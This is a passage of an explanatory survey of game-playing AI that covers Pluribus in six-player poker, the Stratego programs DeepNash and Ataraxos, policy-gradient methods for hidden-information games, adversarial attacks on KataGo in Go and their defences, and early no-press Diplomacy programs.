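Like Libratus, Pluribus started from a blueprint strategy, developed through self-play, for a simplified game. The rules allow any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, but Pluribus considered only one to 14 sizes at each decision, all fractions of the pot. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they picked these sizes by hand from the ones that earlier versions of the program had used most.

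The blueprint treated all 169 distinct starting hands separately. In each later betting round, it sorted every combination of private and shared cards into 200 groups. In the last round, this put about 12 million combinations in each group on average. Libratus had used 1.25 million groups for the same round.

Pluribus computed the blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR, which samples the game tree. Each pass simulates one hand and updates the regrets of only one of the six players, for the decisions that player faced and for any later ones that a different action would have led to.

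Two changes made this faster. Ordinary CFR gives the first, random pass as much weight as any other, so after 100 passes it counts for 1/100 of the total. If each pass is instead weighted by its number, the first counts for only 1/5,050. Pluribus approximated this weighting for the first 400 minutes. Later, in 95% of passes, it skipped most actions with extremely negative regret, much as Libratus had done. Brown and Sandholm suspect that the first change sped up the computation about threefold and the second about twofold, but they didn't measure either effect in the full program.

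### Why the search needs several continuations

Pluribus normally followed the blueprint only in the first betting round, then searched for a better strategy during play. Libratus had always searched to the end of the hand, which takes far too long with several players still in, so Pluribus stopped early, as chess programs do, and estimated the value of the points where it stopped.

In a game with hidden information, those points don't have fixed values. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, Anna chooses first but keeps her choice secret until Ben has chosen. If Anna's program looks one move ahead and models Ben as then playing his equilibrium strategy, all three of her moves appear to be worth zero. Always playing rock then looks as good as any other strategy, although Ben would soon answer it with paper every time. The value of rock depends on how often Anna plays it, which is what the search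 is supposed to decide.

Pluribus dealt with this by giving each player a choice of strategies for the rest of the hand. In the example, suppose Ben can choose always rock, always paper or always scissors. "Always rock" is now worth −1 to Anna, because Ben's best reply is paper. But Ben has to choose without knowing her move, so she can raise her expected result to zero by playing each move with equal probability.

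In poker, each player still in the hand could choose among four continuations. One was the blueprint, and the other three were versions of it that favoured folding, calling or raising. Each version multiplied the probability of its favoured action by five, then scaled all the probabilities so that they added up to 100% again. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version that favours folding folds about 56% of the time. An earlier two-player program by the same researchers had offered this choice only to the opponent, which made the program too cautious. Pluribus could also choose its own continuation.

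The shortened search mattered most in the second betting round. When more than two players started that round, the search stopped at the beginning of the third round or after a second raise, whichever came first. Searches in the third and fourth rounds still ran to the end of the hand.

Before acting, Pluribus worked out a balanced strategy across every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would not reveal its cards. It used "unsafe" search, which assumes that opponents have been playing as expected. Brown and Sandholm reduced the risk that opponents could exploit this assumption by starting each search from the beginning of the current betting round, which allowed for opponents having played differently since then.

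### What it cost

Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. Libratus took roughly 15 million core hours, according to Fortune (2019). During play, Pluribus used two processors and no graphics chips. Libratus used 100 processors, and AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol.

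Brown and Sandholm credit the limited-depth search with most of the saving and estimate that it reduced the computation and memory needed by at least five orders of magnitude. Brown also said that, because Pluribus relied so heavily on search, the blueprint didn't have to be especially good.

### Two experiments

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus at tables with five professionals and one copy of the program, and at tables with one professional and five copies. Each professional had won more than $1 million playing poker.

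| | Five professionals, one copy | One professional, five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13, of whom five played at a time | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, separately |
| Hands | 10,000 | 5,000 each |
| Duration | 12 days | At home, on their own schedules |
| Payment | $50,000 in total, between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on results | $2,000 each, plus $2,000 for the one who did better |
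| Win rate for Pluribus, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Standard error | 25.0 | 14.9 |

A win rate of 48 is very high against professionals, but the first result is less certain than it sounds. It passed a one-tailed test (p = 0.028), which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97. The analysis left out 13 extra hands that the professionals played, and including them would have raised the win rate to 50.9. Facebook (2019) reported a p-value of 0.021, about what the longer sample would give.

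In the second experiment, Elias lost at a rate of 40 and Ferguson at 25, but Ferguson's result alone was not statistically significant. After Brown and Sandholm submitted their paper, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker, played another 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. He lost at a rate of 5, with a standard error of 10. Pluribus beat strong professionals as a group, but these results don't show that it was better than the strongest of them.

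The second format may also have helped the program. All five copies used the same strategy, developed through self-play, so only the human might have been following a different convention. The copies could not deliberately collude, because they had no information about who their opponents were and did not adjust to them.

### Removing luck from 10,000 hands

Ten thousand hands are normally too few to separate skill from luck. Schmid points out that even the 80,000-hand match Claudico lost to professionals in 2015 was not statistically conclusive. To adjust for luck, Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT, a method the DeepStack team had also used.

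Suppose Pluribus is equally likely to get a strong or a weak hand, and the strong hand is worth roughly +6 big blinds and the weak one −2, for an average of +2. AIVAT subtracts the estimate for the hand Pluribus actually got from the result and adds the average.

| Hand | Actual result | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | +7 | 7 − 6 + 2 = +3 |
| Weak | −1 | −1 + 2 + 2 = +3 |

The average is 3 with or without the adjustment, but the adjusted results no longer depend on the cards. If the estimate for the strong hand had been +4, the adjusted results would have been +4 and +2, which vary more but still average 3.

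AIVAT makes the same correction for the program's own random choices, since the researchers know the probability of each one. It also averages over the other hands Pluribus could have held. It can't correct for the humans' choices, because nobody knows their probabilities. In *AIVAT* (2016), Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation of results in two-player no-limit hold'em by about 68% while knowing only one player's strategy. For Pluribus, the variance fell by a factor of about nine, so 10,000 hands gave roughly the same precision as 90,000 hands without AIVAT.

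*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives Pluribus's result against the five professionals before the AIVAT adjustment as −70, with a standard error of 88. Over 10,000 hands, that is a loss of about 700 big blinds, or $70,000 if the chips had been dollars. This raw result is too noisy to show who was better, and is compatible with a true win rate of 48. The claim that Pluribus won this experiment therefore depends entirely on AIVAT.

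Kim and Sandholm also show how someone could misuse the method. By fitting the value estimates to the published hands after seeing them, they made Pluribus and all 13 professionals appear to win more than 2,000 each, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other estimates, they could make any chosen player appear to have won or lost. They conclude that researchers must set the estimates before they see the results. They say the 2019 analysis was correct and they know of no study that broke this rule. However, Sandholm worked on both papers, and outsiders can't repeat the full calculation because Pluribus's action probabilities are not public. When Kim and Sandholm corrected only for the luck of the cards, their estimates ranged from −98 to −22, with standard errors of 75 or more.

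### How it played

Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than professionals do, although conventional advice treats them as a mistake. A player makes a donk bet by calling at the end of one betting round and then opening the next with a bet. Like professionals, Pluribus mostly avoided "limping", or entering a hand by just calling the big blind. It tried limping early in self-play and gradually gave it up, except in the small blind, where a player has already paid half of that bet.

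Its bet sizes also surprised people. Professionals usually use one or two sizes in a given situation, while Pluribus mixed several, including very large ones. Seth Davies thought the most stimulating part of playing against it was the variety of its opening raises, and Jason Les called it "an absolute monster bluffer". Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions truly at random, which people try to do but mostly can't.

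Elias had been less impressed by an early version, which he thought bluffed too much. According to a press report that gwern quoted in the forum thread *Pluribus*, the researchers modified and retrained the program after Elias and other players made suggestions. Human advice therefore influenced it somewhat, even though it trained on no human games. Elias could find no holes in the later version. Another forum member reported that one participant disagreed, saying in a talk that Pluribus wasn't that strong and definitely had holes.

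Brown and Sandholm take the program's fairly steady results over 12 days as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. This is only modest evidence, since the result for the whole experiment was barely distinguishable from zero.

### What six-player poker leaves out

Pluribus played against several opponents but never had to treat any of them as an ally. The rules of poker forbid collusion, the players could not negotiate, and the researchers told them not to team up. Facebook acknowledges that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate or collude, and that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple coordination games.

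Six-player poker may also be closer to the two-player game than it looks. Good players fold most hands at their first decision, so often only two or three players remain when the difficult choices begin. This probably helps explain why methods designed for two players worked so well.

Pluribus did not adapt to individual opponents either, although the professionals kept the same aliases throughout so they could study one another's habits and the program's. A human expert might have won more from the weaker players.

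Each player started every hand with $10,000. Resetting the stacks let the researchers treat each hand as a separate sample, but it removed a large part of tournament poker, where a player who loses most of their chips has to play the next hand with what remains. *Rational AI* (2021), a study of the published hands, notes that the players also did not receive their winnings directly.

### Later work and online poker

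Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that he was done with poker because this had been "the final milestone". Researchers have continued to study other card games with several players. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained programs on a laptop to play a four-player game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. The best program won 43.5% of its games against three copies of a hand-written opponent, where an equally strong player would win 25%. An otherwise identical program that had trained only against that opponent won 37.8%. Patwa suggests that a program training against a fixed opponent keeps encountering the same few situations. Rewarding the program for keeping some randomness in its choices raised its win rate from 37.1% to 43.5%, although a larger reward helped less. Each figure comes from a single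 training run, and the programs never played people.

AIVAT has since become useful for testing language models, which are expensive to run. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that a version from the poker service GTO Wizard made 5,000 two-player hands as informative as about 150,000 without it. At $70 to $300 per thousand hands, playing 150,000 hands would have cost at least $10,500 per model.

Brown and Sandholm published an outline of their algorithms but withheld the code, because people play poker for money. Companies that Sandholm founded also held exclusive rights to most of it. Brown said the poker world would not be happy if they released the code. Professionals had mostly stopped playing two-player limit hold'em, the game that Cepheus essentially solved, but six-player no-limit was very popular. He also said making a superhuman poker program had become quite inexpensive. *Let's Read*,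 a forum commentary on the paper, estimates that a computer that could run Pluribus would cost less than $2,000.

Jimmy Chou, one of the 13 professionals, said that he picked up something new for his own game whenever he played Pluribus. Players also study between games with *solvers*, programs that calculate near-equilibrium strategies. Using one during a hand is called real-time assistance. In *Poker AI*, Pinheiro (2026) argues that online players can no longer be certain that their opponents are human, but gives no figures for how common bots or real-time assistance are. The Pluribus experiments can't show this either, because the professionals knew which player was the program and had agreed not to use software themselves.

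## Stratego: much more hidden information

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, count 1,326 possible two-card hands in Texas hold'em and more than 10³³ ways to arrange one side's 40 hidden pieces in Stratego. (DeepMind's often-quoted figure of 10⁶⁶ covers both sides.) The search methods that succeeded in poker could not handle that many possibilities, and the best human players remained better than every Stratego program until 2025.

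### Why poker methods did not carry over

Stratego players secretly set up their pieces on the four rows nearest them on a ten-by-ten board, then take turns moving one piece. Most pieces move one square at a time, and Bombs and the Flag can't move at all. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually wins. One exception is the low-ranking Spy, which captures the Marshal, the highest rank, if the Spy attacks first. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or leaving the opponent with no legal move.

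DeepStack kept a probability for every hand a player could hold. The same list for Stratego would have 10³³ entries, and a computer updating a billion of them a second would need more than 10¹⁶ years to go through it once. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) has a similar problem because it stores regrets for every decision point. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have managed to use CFR for games with up to about 10¹⁴ decision points.

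Stratego games are also long. A poker hand ends after four betting rounds, while a Stratego game lasts about 1,000 turns, according to *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022). A piece can stay hidden for hundreds of turns, and each move is evidence of what it is. A piece that has moved can't be a Bomb, and one that retreats from a known Colonel is probably weaker than a Colonel.

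### One method for open and hidden games

Before anyone beat the top Stratego players, two groups looked for a single method that would work in games with and without hidden information. Facebook's ReBeL came first. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains ReBeL's main idea with an imaginary referee.

Anna and Ben each receive one of 52 cards, but only the referee looks at them. On her turn, Anna announces how often she would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee chooses an action for her using the probabilities she gave for her actual card. Suppose she says she would raise every time with a king and a quarter of the time with a 2. If the referee raises, both players can work out that she is now four times as likely to have a particular king as a particular 2. Neither player has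 private information, yet the game is strategically the same as the original, in which players see their own cards. A position in this game, called a *public belief state*, consists of the public actions so far and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player could hold.

ReBeL learns the values of such positions by self-play, much as AlphaZero does for board positions, and runs a CFR search at each decision. DeepStack had learned from randomly generated situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from stones placed at random. ReBeL doesn't know the probabilities with which a real opponent chooses each action, so during a match it assumes that the opponent is following the strategy from a randomly chosen step of ReBeL's own search. Brown and colleagues proved that with accurate values this still gives near-equilibrium play on average.

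In two-player no-limit hold'em, ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals that Libratus beat. ReBeL won by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 69. This is convincing evidence that ReBeL was ahead, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that plays four different games. Its search alternates between updating regrets and adding promising positions to the tree.

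| Game | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|
| Chess | Stronger than Stockfish 8 with four threads and one second per move, but weaker than AlphaZero |
| Go | More than 1,100 Elo points above Pachi, but won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | Beat Slumbot, a strong public program, by 7 ± 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand |
| Scotland Yard | Won 55% of games against the best earlier program |

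In Scotland Yard, detectives chase a fugitive around a map of London and see his location only on certain turns. Student of Games won with 400 simulations per search, while its opponent used 10 million. Schmid and colleagues suspect that its generality makes it weaker at chess and Go, because CFR is less efficient than Monte Carlo tree search when nothing is hidden.

Neither ReBeL nor Student of Games could play Stratego. The input to ReBeL's networks grows with the number of hidden possibilities, and Student of Games has to list them all. To avoid this, Schmid and colleagues suggested training a network to generate plausible hidden states and searching only a sample of them.

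### DeepNash and the problem of cycling

DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the problem by not searching. Its neural network takes the information visible to its side as input and outputs a probability for each move. Training the network is the hard part, because self-play with hidden information tends to cycle through strategies without settling on one.

In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Anna wins one unit if the coins match, and Ben wins one if they differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, their current strategies may never stop changing. CFR averages its past strategies, but a neural network stores only its current strategy. Keeping every earlier version of the network takes a lot of memory, and training another network to imitate their average introduces errors.

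DeepNash instead changes the reward so that the current strategy settles down. Adding a penalty of this kind is called *regularisation*:

adjusted reward = reward − η × log(p / p_ref)

Here p is the player's probability of choosing the action, p_ref is the action's probability in a fixed reference strategy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. A matching term for the opponent keeps the game zero-sum.

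Perolat and colleagues give an example with η = 0.2 and a reference strategy in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. Learning settles with Anna showing heads 89.6% of the time and Ben 26.3%. Against Ben's strategy, Anna loses an average of 0.47 with heads and wins 0.47 with tails, so in the ordinary game she would switch to tails. But she already shows tails 104 times as often as in the reference strategy, so the adjustment subtracts 0.2 × log 104 = 0.93 from her payoff each time she shows tails. After the adjustment, both choices are worth about −0.45, so she has no reason to change.

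These strategies are not an equilibrium of the real game, so the algorithm makes them the new reference and starts again. By the same equations, Anna and Ben play heads about 47% and 39% of the time in the second round, and 48% and 50% in the third. The strategies provably approach the true equilibrium of 50% each. Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash also reaches an approximate equilibrium in Stratego, but nobody can check this directly, because finding the best reply to a Stratego strategy is too hard.

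DeepNash was rewarded in training for winning. It learned to set up its pieces as well as move them, and some of its play looks like bluffing. In one game it chased an opponent's 8 with an unidentified Scout, one of the weakest pieces. The opponent mistook the Scout for the Marshal, tried to capture it with the Spy, and lost the Spy. In another game DeepNash had lost two strong pieces but had identified many of its opponent's. Its value function put its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" only because a human observer would naturally describe the moves that way.

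In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, won 42 and placed third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe some of Gravon's players as among the strongest anywhere. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, reply that most serious players had left the site by then, and that its final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, where players did know, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. It clearly played at an expert level, but these results don't support calling it superhuman.

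### How Ataraxos works

Sokota and colleagues first described Ataraxos in November 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. The system uses three networks and combines learning like DeepNash's with a search that samples possible identities for the hidden pieces.

The *setup network* places the 40 pieces one at a time, row by row. The *move network* then chooses which piece to move and where. They learn together by self-play, since the setups determine which games the move network trains on, and the results of those games show which setups are good. The penalties and the training step size start large and shrink together. When the team reduced the penalties too quickly, the program improved fast at first but became predictable and often easy to exploit.

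The third network, called a *belief network*, estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The team trained it on self-play games, where the true identities are available. It predicts one piece at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can produce a complete, plausible arrangement of the opponent's pieces without listing all 10³³ possible arrangements.

To choose a move, Ataraxos does the following:

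1. It samples possible enemy armies from the belief network.
2. For each legal move, it plays on from these sampled positions for up to 40 plies, using the move network for both sides.
3. It averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches.
4. It adjusts the move network's probabilities to favour moves with higher values, and picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

In the last step, Ataraxos looks for the probabilities that maximise

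average value − 0.002 × (distance from random play) − 0.02 × (distance from the move network)

where "distance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose there are two moves. The move network gives A 90% and B 10%, and the search estimates their values at 0.10 and 0.14. The formula raises B to about 46%. Without the last term, it would give B almost 100%, although a gap of 0.04 might be only an error in the estimates.

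This caution was essential. In computer tests, the move network was rated 2,095 Elo on its own and 2,218 with the search, but only 1,733 when the search ran without the last term. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. When they replaced the belief network with estimates that assumed the opponent played at random, the rating fell from 2,218 to 2,148, so more than half of the benefit of searching comes from knowing which armies are likely.

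Ataraxos learned without human games, but people still chose how to describe the board to it. Its input records whether each piece has ever threatened, avoided or protected another, and where and how each captured piece was lost. The team also wrote a simulator designed to run about 10 million moves a second. They limit their claims about practical uses to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

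### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games online against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all the games.

The match gave Niemeijer several advantages that DeepNash's opponents on Gravon had lacked. The games took place over three weeks so he could prepare between them, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who had helped develop DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

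If each decisive game had been a coin toss, the chance of winning at least 15 of 16 would be about 1 in 3,900. Although the games were not independent, since Niemeijer was changing his tactics, such a large margin is hard to explain by luck. He is only one player, but the following August, people at the world championship won only two of 40 demonstration games against Ataraxos. Together, these results are good evidence of superhuman play.

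Ataraxos often put its Flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and placed strong pieces near the front more often than people do. When behind, it stalled and harassed its opponent so persistently that some players would call it rude.

The team also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, in which each side has only eight pieces. Its belief network wasn't ready when testing began, so it played the first three series without search.

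| Opponent | World rank | Search | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The 26–21 result could easily be luck. Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos scored 55% against Niemeijer without search. With search it scored 67%, even though he had by then had 50 games to study its style. Fifty games are too few to measure the benefit of search precisely, and the computer tests are better evidence that it helps.

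The same general design also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

### The comparison with DeepNash

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training hardware | 1,024 of Google's chips for two to three months | 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four for four days |
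| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Less than $8,000 |
| World championship demonstrations | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Sokota and colleagues made both cost estimates, and the one for DeepNash relies on a DeepMind researcher's memory of how long training took. Each estimate covers a single training run and excludes earlier experiments. These limitations are too small to explain the gap. Ataraxos cost less partly because its software was faster and partly because it needed only about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash.

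The two programs never played each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Ataraxos has the better championship results, although the two programs faced different people in different years.

### Do hidden-information games need special algorithms?

Ataraxos learns by a *policy gradient* method, which makes an action more likely if its result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. AlphaGo's self-play network learned by a simple version of this method. A widely used version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much the policy can change at each step. Researchers long believed that the cycling problem would make such general methods fail in games with hidden information, so they developed specialised alternatives.

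*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested this belief in more than 7,000 training runs. The tests used five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks. The specialised methods, including the one behind DeepNash, did not outperform PPO and two other general policy gradient methods. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies configured PPO badly. It needs a larger reward for keeping its choices random than researchers normally use in single-player tasks.

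Four of the study's nine authors also worked on Ataraxos, so the two results are not independent. The study compared only methods that learn without a model of the game, so it does not show that search and CFR are obsolete. In two-player hold'em, *BluffJAX* (2026) found that a hybrid of PPO and one of the specialised methods usually failed to break even against ReBeL, despite training on twice as much data. The comparison did not include plain PPO, so the poor result may be specific to the hybrid.

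Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found a remaining weakness in the standard methods. PPO judges a move by what happened afterwards, which depends partly on the players' later random choices. This noise fades in most single-player tasks as the program settles on the best actions, but it never does in poker or Stratego, because good players have to keep randomising. Fan and Farina averaged over the actions the players could have taken at each later step, similar to how AIVAT removes luck from poker results. This lowered exploitability by more than 15% in medium-sized games, and their program beat Slumbot without search.

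The strongest support from another group comes from work on Generals.io, an online game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the squares next to their own territory, and both can move every half second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program with PPO for seven days on four graphics processors. The program played only against the current version of itself, used no human games, and was rewarded based only on whether it won or lost. Schmid had previously worked on DeepStack and Student of Games, which both relied on CFR.

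The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. With play at two moves a second, some of its advantage may come from human mistakes rather than better strategy.

Training on the win or loss alone worked only because the team made the early games easier. With the bases at their normal distance, a program moving at random almost never captures one, so it gets no reward to learn from. The team started with the bases two to six squares apart and moved them further apart as the program improved.

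## What self-play misses: attacks on KataGo and the game of Diplomacy

The program that topped the Generals.io rankings trained only against the current version of itself. A program trained this way gets little practice against opponents who play very differently from it. In 2022 researchers exploited this to beat the Go program KataGo with a strategy that loses to amateurs. Self-play causes a different problem in games where players need allies, and the best-studied example is Diplomacy. A program that has only cooperated with copies of itself may not have learned to cooperate with people.

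### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network solely to beat KataGo. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker played it repeatedly and learned from the results. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

The attacker used Monte Carlo tree search, but it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. A program in self-play can use its own network for this because its opponent is a copy. Using KataGo's network let the attacker find moves that KataGo would answer badly, even though a good reply would refute them.

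An untrained network almost always loses to KataGo, so it has difficulty learning how to win. The team therefore trained the attacker against an early version of KataGo first, moved on to later versions whenever the attacker was winning often enough, and finally let KataGo search more before each move.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and left some hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. People normally remove hopeless stones before counting, but under the Tromp-Taylor rules that KataGo had trained with, territory that contains them counts for neither side. The attacker trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of their games when KataGo played without search. When the team stopped KataGo from passing early, the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

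The team then trained a new attacker against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often it detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late.

Go programmers measure search in *visits*, the number of simulations a program runs before each move. The attacker used 600 visits in these games, and KataGo played without the fix to its passing behavior.

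| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo resist attacks but does not make it safe from them. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, or search steps, per move. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

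Training this attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start with which a professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs. The attacking program itself, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two of those programs.

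### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was under way. After some months of this training, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

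In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Won by a new attacker when the defender used 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Start some self-play games from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, nine times | 42% |
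| Replace KataGo's type of neural network | 78% |

The first two defences seem to have made KataGo harder to beat, since the original attacker still won 82% of its games against an undefended KataGo using a million visits. But all three defended programs kept losing to ring attacks. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo's network had to learn each variation almost separately.

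Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not involve a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation. It did worse when KataGo searched more.

In the alternating defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat every attacker it had met in training, though it rarely reached a 100% win rate. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker separately from this process. It won 81% of its games against the final version of KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

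The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals but had the same weakness.

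That leaves self-play as a likely cause, since a program that always plays an equally strong copy of itself has little reason to explore strange positions. But Tseng and colleagues could not rule out a weakness of neural networks in general. They suggest training against many more kinds of attack, letting a program keep learning while people try to exploit it, or using methods like DeepNash's, which aim at an equilibrium.

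### What "superhuman" means for KataGo

KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games, and even in 2026 Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap to win his match against it. But the versions that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues tested could lose to a human player who had studied the ring attack, even one far from the world's best.

*Exploitability* measures this worst case. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 97.3% of its games averages about +0.95. Perfect players who take each colour equally often would average zero, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least about 0.95, close to the 1 that a program that always loses would score.

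An idealised form of self-play would reach an unexploitable equilibrium in Go, but actual self-play reaches only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, mostly ones that both copies of the program consider sensible. Professionals usually reach similar positions, so a match against them reveals little about the rest. KataGo came out in 2019 and many people used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

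How much the worst case matters depends on what people use the program for. A student reviewing an ordinary game can still learn a lot from KataGo. Someone who bet money on it against strangers would have to worry that one of them knows how to attack it. Reports would be clearer if they separated a program's results against strong players from its results against opponents trained to beat it.

### Conventions in Diplomacy

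The map in Diplomacy has 34 *supply centres*, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, players write an order for each of their units. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or carry an army across water. Players can support one another's units, but the support works only if it matches the other unit's order exactly. With about 26 possible orders per unit and up to 17 units, a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders each turn.

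If nobody reaches 18 centres, researchers usually score each player by squaring their number of centres and dividing by the sum of everyone's squares. If four players finish with 10, 8, 8 and 8 centres, the leader gets 34% and the others 22% each. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

Many researchers started with "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play it without using human games. On each turn, one network proposes some plausible sets of orders for each player, and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. Regret matching then finds an approximate equilibrium among those choices. Good orders can be extremely rare. In one position, only about one in a million of Austria's possible turns would dislodge a key French unit. DORA therefore also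 tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in its best plans.

DORA did very well in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. Against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked, it scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. Like KataGo, it was still easy to exploit, and a program that trained specifically against it won 90.5% of the time.

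In seven-player Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot was an earlier program based on human games.

| One player | Six opponents | Average score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

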